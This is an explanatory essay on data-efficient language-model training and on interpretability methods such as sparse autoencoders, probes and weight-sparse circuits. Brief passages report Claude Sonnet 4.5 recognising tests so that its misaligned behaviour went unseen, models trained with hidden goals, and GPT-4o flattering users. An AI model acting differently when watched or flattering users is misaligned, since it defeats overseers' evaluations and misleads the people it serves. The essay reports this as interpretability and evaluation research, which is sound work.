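Faster GPU code wins speedrun records but does not help someone with 100 million tokens and unlimited time. That person has to make the model generalise better, which means using the text it has seen to better predict text it has not. Any finite body of text is consistent with a vast number of patterns, and every learning method favours some of them over others. The less text there is, the more the result depends on which patterns the method favours. One might hope that continued improvement would require finding out why neural networks favour the patterns they do, which would be a large part of a theory of deep learning.

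The human brain counts somewhat against the hope that pursuing sample efficiency will force researchers to develop a theory of generalisation. Evolution produced a very sample-efficient learner through variation and selection, without any understanding. That took hundreds of millions of years, but researchers with a cluster of GPUs can also try variants and keep the best. The methods that have won so far are better evidence of whether sample efficiency requires a theory.

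### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on computation

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, trained their models on 200 million tokens of web text. The obvious way to use more computation on a fixed text is to train on it repeatedly, and each pass is called an epoch. This helped at first, but eventually the models overfitted, and their loss on held-out text rose as they fitted the training text more closely. Larger models also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team reported a best loss of 3.75 from this standard recipe.

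The team then turned to regularisation, which covers any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They used weight decay, which keeps parameters small by shrinking each one slightly at every step. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Once the team had tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each size, larger models did better again. Their losses followed the curve

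L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 3.43. This limit is the asymptote, and the team used it to estimate what a recipe could achieve with unlimited computation. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives 3.47, so making the model bigger could gain only another 0.04 nats. The team fitted three constants to just four model sizes, which leaves little room to check that the curve has the right shape. Repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the asymptote by up to 0.02.

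To get below 3.43, they used an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the text. The ensemble's prediction is an average of its members' predictions. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.26. If their probabilities are averaged, the right token gets 0.45 both times, and the loss is 0.80. (The team averaged the models' raw scores, which are on a logarithmic scale, but the benefit arises in a similar way.)

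An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 asymptote. As the number of members grew, the estimated limit was 3.34, or 3.27 if each member trained for longer with less weight decay. Those changes made the individual models overfit more but improved the ensemble. Finally, the team estimated the limit for infinitely many infinitely large models by fitting a curve through the asymptotes of other curves.

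| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last figure means the standard recipe would need about 1.03 billion tokens to match what the best recipe could do with 200 million. On a logarithmic scale, weight decay and ensembling each account for about half of the gain. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as sample-efficient as the standard recipe, so a good part of the headline number is extrapolation. The advantage was similar at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

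Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces this by training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one. The team had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had 3.32. The student, at one-eighth the size of the ensemble, reached 3.36 and kept 83 percent of the benefit. More surprisingly, a student also did better than a single teacher of its own size, even though the teacher had written the only new training text.

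The gains also appeared on benchmarks, which the team looked at only after choosing its recipes. The best ensemble was 9 percent better on average than the best model without the extra regularisation. When the team trained an existing model further on mathematical text, an ensemble with 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

None of the techniques was new. Kim and colleagues write that their methods "mirror classical techniques" from the years when deep learning had little data. They discovered how badly the usual settings suited scarce text, and how much better the old techniques worked when combined.

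Theory had a mixed record here. The theory of regression, a much simpler kind of learning, had already predicted that well-tuned regularisation would make larger models reliably better. An existing theory by Allen-Zhu and Li also suggests that ensembles help because, when several features of the data would each support a good prediction, one network tends to learn only one of them, and different networks learn different ones. But some theoretical models of scaling had implied that a single large model should beat an ensemble of smaller ones, and the experiments contradicted them. The team achieved the lower loss without having to settle which theory was right.

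### The Slowrun

In February 2026, a company called Q Labs turned the same problem into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest held-out loss wins. Three tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour and two hours on eight H100s. The unlimited track allows up to 64 H100s for a week, about 100,000 times the computation of a single ordinary pass through the text.

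The unlimited track started at 3.402 with one heavily regularised model and had reached 3.001 by 23 April. The table groups the track's records by what changed.

| Change | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| Average eight models instead of using one | 0.138 |
| Adjust the network's design | 0.079 |
| Train each model 1.5 times as long | 0.019 |
| Train each model partly to imitate the one before it | 0.040 |
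| Larger ensembles, repeated layers, a larger model and tuning | 0.081 |
| Average probabilities instead of raw scores, and train 20 models | 0.021 |
| Further design changes, a variant of Muon and more models | 0.023 |

A third of the progress came on the second day, from averaging eight copies of the starting model. At least half came from ensembling and distillation, but the exact share is unclear because several records combined them with other changes. The final entry used about 350 times as much computation as the first.

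On 19 March, Q Labs announced that it had reached tenfold sample efficiency. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched what a standard model would have learned from a billion tokens. Part of the gain came from looping, in which the network runs some of its layers several times before continuing. The best arrangement was to start looping halfway through training, repeat layers 15 to 24 four times, and not loop the last few layers. Q Labs calls these rules heuristics and says they still need formalising.

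Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further in June, with a loss of 2.987 and about 12.9 times the sample efficiency of the baseline. Training many models from scratch is wasteful, so they collected most of theirs along the way:

1. Raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of two epochs, and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. The high rate moves the network somewhere new, and the low rate lets it settle.
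2. After a warm-up period, train the network partly to match the predictions of the last saved copy. This is chain distillation.
3. Use a small set of held-out text to work out how much weight each copy should get, and combine their predictions.

With 256 epochs in total, the method reached 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight independently trained models. It needed only about 56 epochs to match them.

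The team motivates the method with Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting that averages over every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can carry this out, so the team instead chose the weights that gave the lowest held-out loss, and simplicity plays no direct part. The team also cites close precedents for the individual techniques. Other researchers published ensembles of saved copies in 2017 and distillation from earlier copies in 2019, and the idea of learning how to weight an ensemble dates from 1992. The new step was to keep every copy in the ensemble and have each one learn from the one before.

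A theoretical result from 1995 does help explain why this works. It states that, for squared errors, an ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus the amount by which they disagree. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with an average of 10. Their mean prediction is 11, and each differs from it by 3, so the disagreement is 3² = 9. The ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1. Chain distillation improves each copy but also makes the copies more alike, and the theory does not predict which effect is larger. Mandal and colleagues had to run the experiment to find out, and removing chain distillation raised the loss from 3.003 to 3.028.

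The method also takes a lot of computation to use. The 256-epoch version did best with all 128 saved copies, so 128 networks had to run to predict each token, although smaller groups kept most of the gain. The method also remains far from human learning. The best version answered 49 percent of the questions on a multiple-choice test of school science. Even if the 12.9-fold gain carried over to the largest models, it would reduce a 50,000-fold gap with people to about 3,900-fold. Q Labs calls the method's behaviour at larger scales an open question.

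### Methods that began with a hypothesis

Lee and colleagues suspected that learning to work out hidden rules would help a model learn language, so they trained models on cellular automata before any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to one hidden rule, so predicting its next state requires working out the rule from earlier states. This training lowered perplexity on language by 5.7 percent in a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The LessWrong post presents this work as a clean example of an easy gain that nobody had yet taken.

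In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reproduced the effect at 5.4 percent in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. The effect disappeared when they reduced the spread of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. Both methods improved, but ordinary training improved more and caught up. They also found that, with the same total computation and only 100 million tokens of real text, training on the text repeatedly gave a lower loss than using some of the computation on cellular automata, nested brackets or another artificial language.

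The hypothesis had some support. When the artificial training was added to the ordinary training instead of replacing part of it, it helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of text, but not at a billion. Stern and colleagues also found that models forget what they learned from the artificial data once language training begins. Mixing the two kinds of data prevented the forgetting but did not significantly lower the loss on real text. These results taught them something about how networks learn, but would not have earned them a place on a leaderboard.

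BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, has tested the popular idea that people learn quickly because adults give them simple material first. According to the LessWrong post, entries that ordered their training text from simple to complex showed little improvement. The author therefore doubts that curricula explain human learning. The result is weak evidence about children, who choose much of what they attend to and can ask questions, but it suggests that an ordering that sounds sensible for a child won't help a transformer much.

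A more successful idea uses the relationships between documents, which ordinary training treats as unrelated even when they discuss the same thing. Yang and colleagues trained a model to write one document from another on a similar subject, then used it to produce extra training text. According to the LessWrong post, in models with 3 and 6 billion parameters this gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. The researchers noticed a specific kind of information that standard training was missing and found a way to use it, which is much closer to what the hopeful argument predicts.

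The largest investment in finding something fundamentally new has not yet produced evidence either way. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion in October 2026. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture capital firm and early investor, calls data-efficient models the bottleneck to the next stage of AI. The laboratory's name likens today's reliance on scale to early aircraft designers' copying of birds' flapping wings. But *Flapping Airplanes*, an entry in NeuronFeed's directory of AI companies, describes the laboratory as secretive about its research directions, so the valuation shows only what investors hope for.

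### What a limit filters out

Q Labs acknowledges that the speedrun has improved sample efficiency, since using less text is one way to train faster. The Slowrun's own starting point uses Muon, which beat three other optimisers in the company's tests. But Q Labs objects that a speed limit "filters out an entire class of algorithms" that would learn more from the same data.

The results support this. Training eight copies of a model takes eight times the computation, so the change that helped most on the unlimited track would be far too slow to win a race. Even within the Slowrun, the one-hour track leaves too little time to train a large ensemble, and several records there instead came from averaging the parameters of one model at different points in its training. The best loss on that track had reached 3.195 by late April, when the unlimited track was already at 3.001. Researchers who had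 only worked under a time limit could easily have concluded that ensembles were not worth using.

However, a limit on data also has loopholes, and one is the question of what counts as data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses the framework of Kim and colleagues but adds text written by an outside model. If that model learned from a much larger body of text, some of what it learned can reach the new model without appearing in the token count. The speedrun's hint table similarly raised doubts about what a loss of 3.28 still measured.

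Unlimited computation is a bigger loophole. Slowrun entrants with enough GPUs can reliably lower the loss by training more models and averaging them, without learning why this works. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Byrnes makes the related point that going over the same data several times helps anyone who is short of data but does little to explain why people learn from so much less of it.

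The 15-minute track closes most of that loophole because it limits both the text and the computation. By late April its entrants had lowered the loss from 3.428 to 3.332 in nine steps. The largest step lowered the loss by 0.018 nats by switching to SwiGLU, a component that many language models already used. Others included a network layout borrowed from medical imaging, parameter averaging, and a better way of shuffling the documents. Even with both limits, entrants had plenty of known techniques to try.

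## Interpretability with and without a score

Entrants in these contests don't have to explain anything, whereas the goal of mechanistic interpretability is to explain what computations a trained network performs. Its researchers have no score to chase, but they also have no score to expose their mistakes. A speedrun entrant with a wrong theory soon finds out because the loss doesn't fall, while an interpretability researcher can publish a wrong theory with a persuasive diagram. A score would catch some of these mistakes, but researchers would then compete to raise it.

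The researcher Zach Furman argues that the working habits of mainstream machine learning don't suit interpretability. People who try to make models more capable can work fast and rely on weak statistics because bad ideas eventually fail on public benchmarks such as ImageNet. Interpretability researchers have inherited these habits, but they have no agreed measure of whether someone has understood a network. In Furman's view, several interpretability methods attracted great excitement and then stalled when follow-up work found that their insights were mostly noise, easy to fake, or true only in hand-picked cases. Furman advises researchers to ask where they could be fooling themselves and what concrete test would reveal it.

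One of Furman's examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study that tested several ways of making these maps. When the researchers replaced all of a network's parameters with random ones, many of the methods produced nearly the same map as before, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Many also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People naturally look at edges, which is probably why the maps had seemed convincing. In another experiment, people who saw saliency maps were no better at predicting a network's answers, though a later study found a slight improvement.

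### Neuroscience on a known chip

Furman suggests borrowing standards from mature sciences such as physics or neuroscience. Neuroscience may be a poor choice, judging by an experiment Furman also cites. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, from the instructions it carries out down to its individual transistors. A simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up one of three video games, which is better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

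They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that the games happen to use differently, so it would be a mistake to follow the usual reasoning and call some of the 385 "Donkey Kong transistors". Researchers who ablate part of a neural network and name it after whatever stops working can make the same mistake.

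The other methods also gave results that would have looked respectable in a paper about the brain.

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are a side effect of the computation |
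| Check whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | In one game, the accumulator has no effect on the registers | It does affect them |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock | True, but it reveals little about how the chip processes information |

Electrical engineering students learn that the chip reads an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small memory stores and a circuit that does arithmetic. None of these results comes close to that explanation. Jonas and Kording accept that they used the methods naively. Disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. They recommend that scientists first try a method on a system they already understand.

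### Test networks with known answers

*InterpBench* (2024) applies this advice to transformers. It is a collection of 86 small networks, each trained to carry out a known algorithm through a known circuit (a set of connected parts within the network). Researchers can run a circuit-finding method on one of these networks and compare the result with the known circuit. One such method, ACDC, did substantially better than subnetwork probing, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of edge attribution patching.

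Interpretability can have a score, but the score has a weakness that is hard to remove. Researchers who train a test network realistically can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected. InterpBench avoids this problem by forcing each network to learn a particular algorithm, but the result may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. Each InterpBench network also has only one algorithm to find, whereas a language model has a vast number. Furman welcomes tests of this kind but doesn't think people can simply try to raise the score, as they do with capability benchmarks.

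A bad result is more informative than a good one here. A method that can't find the only circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to work on a large language model, but one that finds it may still fail on the large model.

### Looking before counting

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, thinks the field should rely less on scores for now. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, he and Jermyn point out that young sciences often begin with observations and become quantitative later. For example, people had to discover cells before they could count white blood cells. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right things to look for.

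Olah and Jermyn object to papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure the metric carefully. Error bars show how precise the measurement is, but the usual weakness is that nobody has checked whether the metric tracks the property. Their own team made this mistake while trying to improve sparse autoencoders. The summary numbers for one change looked promising, and the researchers realised the numbers were misleading only when they later inspected individual features.

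One proposed way to judge observations is to look for the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope pass this test. Saliency maps fail it because most of their detail comes from the photograph rather than the network.

This is a sensible way to establish that something is there, but it helps much less in working out what it means. The microprocessor's activity had a lot of real structure, including its clock signal, but finding that structure did little to explain the chip. Olah and Jermyn themselves say it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

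### How a sparse autoencoder gets its scores

Sparse autoencoders are the field's largest experiment with numerical targets. The problem they address is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, a characteristic pattern of activity across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. A basic version works like this:

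1. Run text through the language model and record the activity at one layer, a list of numbers x for each token.
2. Multiply x by a matrix, add a constant to each result, and replace negative results with zero. This gives a much longer list z, mostly zeros, in which each entry is the strength of one feature.
3. Multiply z by a second matrix, whose columns are the features' directions, and add another set of constants. The result is x̂, a reconstruction of x.
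4. Adjust the matrices and constants to lower ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z), averaged over many tokens.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned 2,304 numbers per token from the model Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

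Researchers have mostly ranked autoencoders by reconstruction error and the number of active features, with lower being better for both. But an autoencoder can do very well on both with the wrong features. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes with four perpendicular directions of length 1, one each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is the sum of the red and square directions. An autoencoder with these four features reconstructs every object perfectly with two active features, each of strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ.

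A second autoencoder might instead have one feature for each combination of colour and shape, such as red squares or blue circles. It also reconstructs every object perfectly, but with only one active feature, at a strength of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Training would therefore favour the second autoencoder, even though it has no feature for red. Anyone who studied its features might conclude that the network doesn't separate colour from shape. In a real model, an autoencoder can use some of the active features it saves this way to represent other details, so that both its penalty and its reconstruction error fall.

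Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with good reconstruction scores also find the right features, using artificial data generated from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so autoencoders can find the right features under favourable conditions.

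Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training it had restricted. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could turn by at most about 37 degrees.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic rating of how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
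| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An autoencoder that has barely moved from its random starting point should not do almost as well as a fully trained one on a good measure of meaningful features. These results don't prove that the fully trained features are meaningless, though, since the restricted versions could still learn quite a lot. Researchers could have run this control years earlier, because a very similar one exposed flaws in saliency maps in 2018.

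### Autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and wanted evidence that did not depend on interpretability's own measures. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tried to detect when a chatbot user was asking for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on nearly as many unfamiliar ones, some of which contained new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions). They expected detectors using the autoencoder's features to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because relying on a few meaningful features should make them less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

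The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's raw numbers with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

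The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activity. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that the task needed, and a researcher who tested it only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed.

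Smith and colleagues draw only cautious conclusions from one task. Harmful intent may be too fuzzy a concept for any short list of features to capture, and they are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. The autoencoder also helped them find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting the data helped the linear probe too.

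Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws as well. They tested autoencoders on many more datasets, with similarly disappointing results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which kept disappearing once they worked hard on a competing method. DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders and advised others to put much less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and error.

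### The pragmatic turn

The Google DeepMind team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its work by proxy tasks, objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. The team thinks it would have learned much faster in 2024 if it had used such tasks instead of reconstruction error. It had never known what a lower but still substantial error would allow anyone to do. It also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if that is only reading a model's written reasoning.

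Its main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate had fallen to 0 percent, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, but well enough to show that the tests were misleading.

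Christopher Potts of Stanford defends interpretability against its critics, but he makes a related concession in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had to find a circuit inside the model to fix it. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually fail.

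Critics of the pragmatic approach think it combines the drawbacks of both alternatives. Working with a network's internals is slow, and pragmatic researchers have to compete with people who skip that work. The critics expect projects to survive if they improve the chosen metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. One critic describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for intervention, and expects the second to take over because its results are easier to read.

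DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and challenge colleagues to discover it. Another kind of proxy task is to test a prediction that follows from an explanation and might turn out to be false. However, predictions about different phenomena are harder to rank against each other than detection scores, so the critics' worry about incentives remains. The team also accepts that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector that only catches models when they write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test but miss every lie the model doesn't announce.

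Even the Sonnet work began with a question rather than a target. According to DeepMind's essay, someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards believing it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Trying to maximise the rate of bad behaviour would also have ruined the measurement, since the purpose was to find the true rate.

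In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objects that researchers who must say in advance how their work will be useful are unlikely to make major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what people would do with their theories. Ngo also suggests that AI researchers were trying to understand cognition until deep learning led them to set this aside and "optimize for more legible metrics". Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work, and that Newton and Darwin are a selective sample because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

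### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives an incomplete and often misleading picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger. It should also be more durable, because people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

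Gao wants to keep scores but make them stricter. One possible test is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still works as well. Existing methods all score exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. But a researcher who adopts a stricter measure has to work harder for a result that looks no more impressive. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour, though this is hard to arrange.

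A sceptical reader replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The reader still wants ambitious research to continue, partly because its findings are more likely to apply to very different systems.

### Networks trained to be readable

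Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights (the parameters that connect one part of the network to another) in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

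They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss at or below 0.15. They replaced each removed part's activity with its average over the training data, so it could no longer respond to the input. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same pre-training loss.

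The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit detects whether a list of numbers is nested inside a second list, which affects how many brackets should close it. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In an invented example where each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one open bracket averages 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the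 team tested long lists, the model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is understanding in the demanding sense, because the researchers used an explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

The successes so far are small in scale. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The team also admits that a small circuit isn't necessarily an understandable one, so circuit size is another metric that is only a proxy for understandability.

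The biggest obstacle to weight sparsity is the computation it requires. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, training with one-hundredth of the computation makes the loss above its irreducible floor about 2.3 times as large. A laboratory that kept only changes that lowered pre-training loss would therefore reject weight sparsity.

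One member of the team has since called the estimate pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work and had not tried very hard to make it efficient. The researcher doubts that sparse training will ever match ordinary training, but thinks the gap could shrink a lot. Even a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, or roughly one generation of GPT, would be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. DeepMind's team, however, sees no sign that readable models will become efficient enough for use at the frontier. The sparse models become both more capable and easier to interpret when the sparse-training team adds parameters but keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed. However, that team has been unable to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

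Gao had conceded in 2025 that randomly chosen parts of a sparse model were usually much harder to interpret than the parts in the published circuits. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported progress by looking for explanations of single weights and requiring each explanation to pass two complementary checks. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, far more than in dense ones. The comparison included Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, as a control, so the result doesn't just reflect a procedure that can explain anything. The work doesn't make sparse models more efficient, and it leaves open how to find equally readable parts in a dense network.

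*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to interpret models, using a score. The assistant receives a model's internal activity and has to predict the model's behaviour, which it presumably can't do well without learning something about how the model works. More data and computation should improve it, as they do a language model. But the assistant might understand the model while people still do not, so the essay suggests splitting the assistant into two parts. The first compresses the activity into a short list of concepts, and the second answers questions using only that list. People can read the list too, but the training score depends on whether the second part can use it, so the essay also suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people do with its help.

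## Research that takes explanation as its goal

Interpretability researchers mostly study trained networks. Other researchers want to explain training itself, including what a network learns first, which settings matter and why the loss falls as it does. In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors named this research "learning mechanics" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They hope to predict a network's behaviour without following each parameter, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

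Machine-learning researchers have a great advantage over physicists because they can record every parameter, gradient and loss, and they already know the exact rule that updates the parameters. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than missing information. Complete data may not be enough, however, since in the experiment on the MOS 6502 chip, complete recordings did little to explain the chip.

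### What a theory would have to do

A theorist can spend years on an elegant idea that leads nowhere. The 2026 paper therefore sets seven requirements.

| Requirement | What the theory has to do |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | Start from the real training procedure and eventually justify every shortcut |
| Mathematical | Make exact statements about quantities |
| Predictive | Agree with simple experiments that anyone can repeat |
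| Comprehensive | Cover training, internal activity and final parameters in one picture |
| Intuitive | Make deep learning less mysterious |
| Useful | Reduce tuning, help people design datasets and support safety work |
| Humble | State where it stops applying |

Outsiders can check whether a theory is predictive and useful, but they will disagree about whether it is intuitive. Humility about a theory's scope also carries a risk. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks. A careless theorist could excuse any failed prediction by declaring the case out of scope, so theorists have to state the limits before the experiment.

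Evidence could refute at least one of the group's central beliefs. They suspect that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates continuous air. If so, finite size saves money but otherwise only makes a network worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would prove them wrong.

### Five lines of evidence

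Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, are simple enough to solve exactly. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues worked out how they learn, under certain assumptions about the data and the starting values. In a two-layer network, if the data contain a pattern of strength s and the network has learned it to strength a, then a grows at a rate of 2a(s − a). Growth is slow while a is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. Stronger patterns are learned sooner. Starting from 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 is half learned after 1.9 units of time, one of strength 1 after 3.5, and one of strength 0.5 after 6.2. Ordinary networks often learn in a similar order, with simpler functions first. Springer and colleagues used the same behaviour to explain why long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune.

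Theorists found two kinds of training by letting a network's width, the number of units in each layer, go to infinity. In "lazy" training, the output changes but the internal activity hardly does, while in "rich" training the network develops new internal features. Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with three, and produced both kinds by changing only a multiplier on the larger network's output. The 200 units lined up with the three in the target when the multiplier was 0.1, but when it was 30 they barely moved, even though the loss fell.

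Theorists also look for simple regularities in ordinary training. Suppose the parameters lie near the bottom of a valley whose curvature is λ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies their distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.02 and λ is 90, the factor is −0.8, so the parameters jump across the valley but end up closer to the bottom. If λ is 110, the factor is −1.2 and each jump is bigger than the last. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 100 here. Cohen and colleagues found that when each step uses all the training data, the largest curvature in typical networks rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Later work showed that it stays there because the jumps across the valley push the parameters towards flatter ground, but nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises in the first place.

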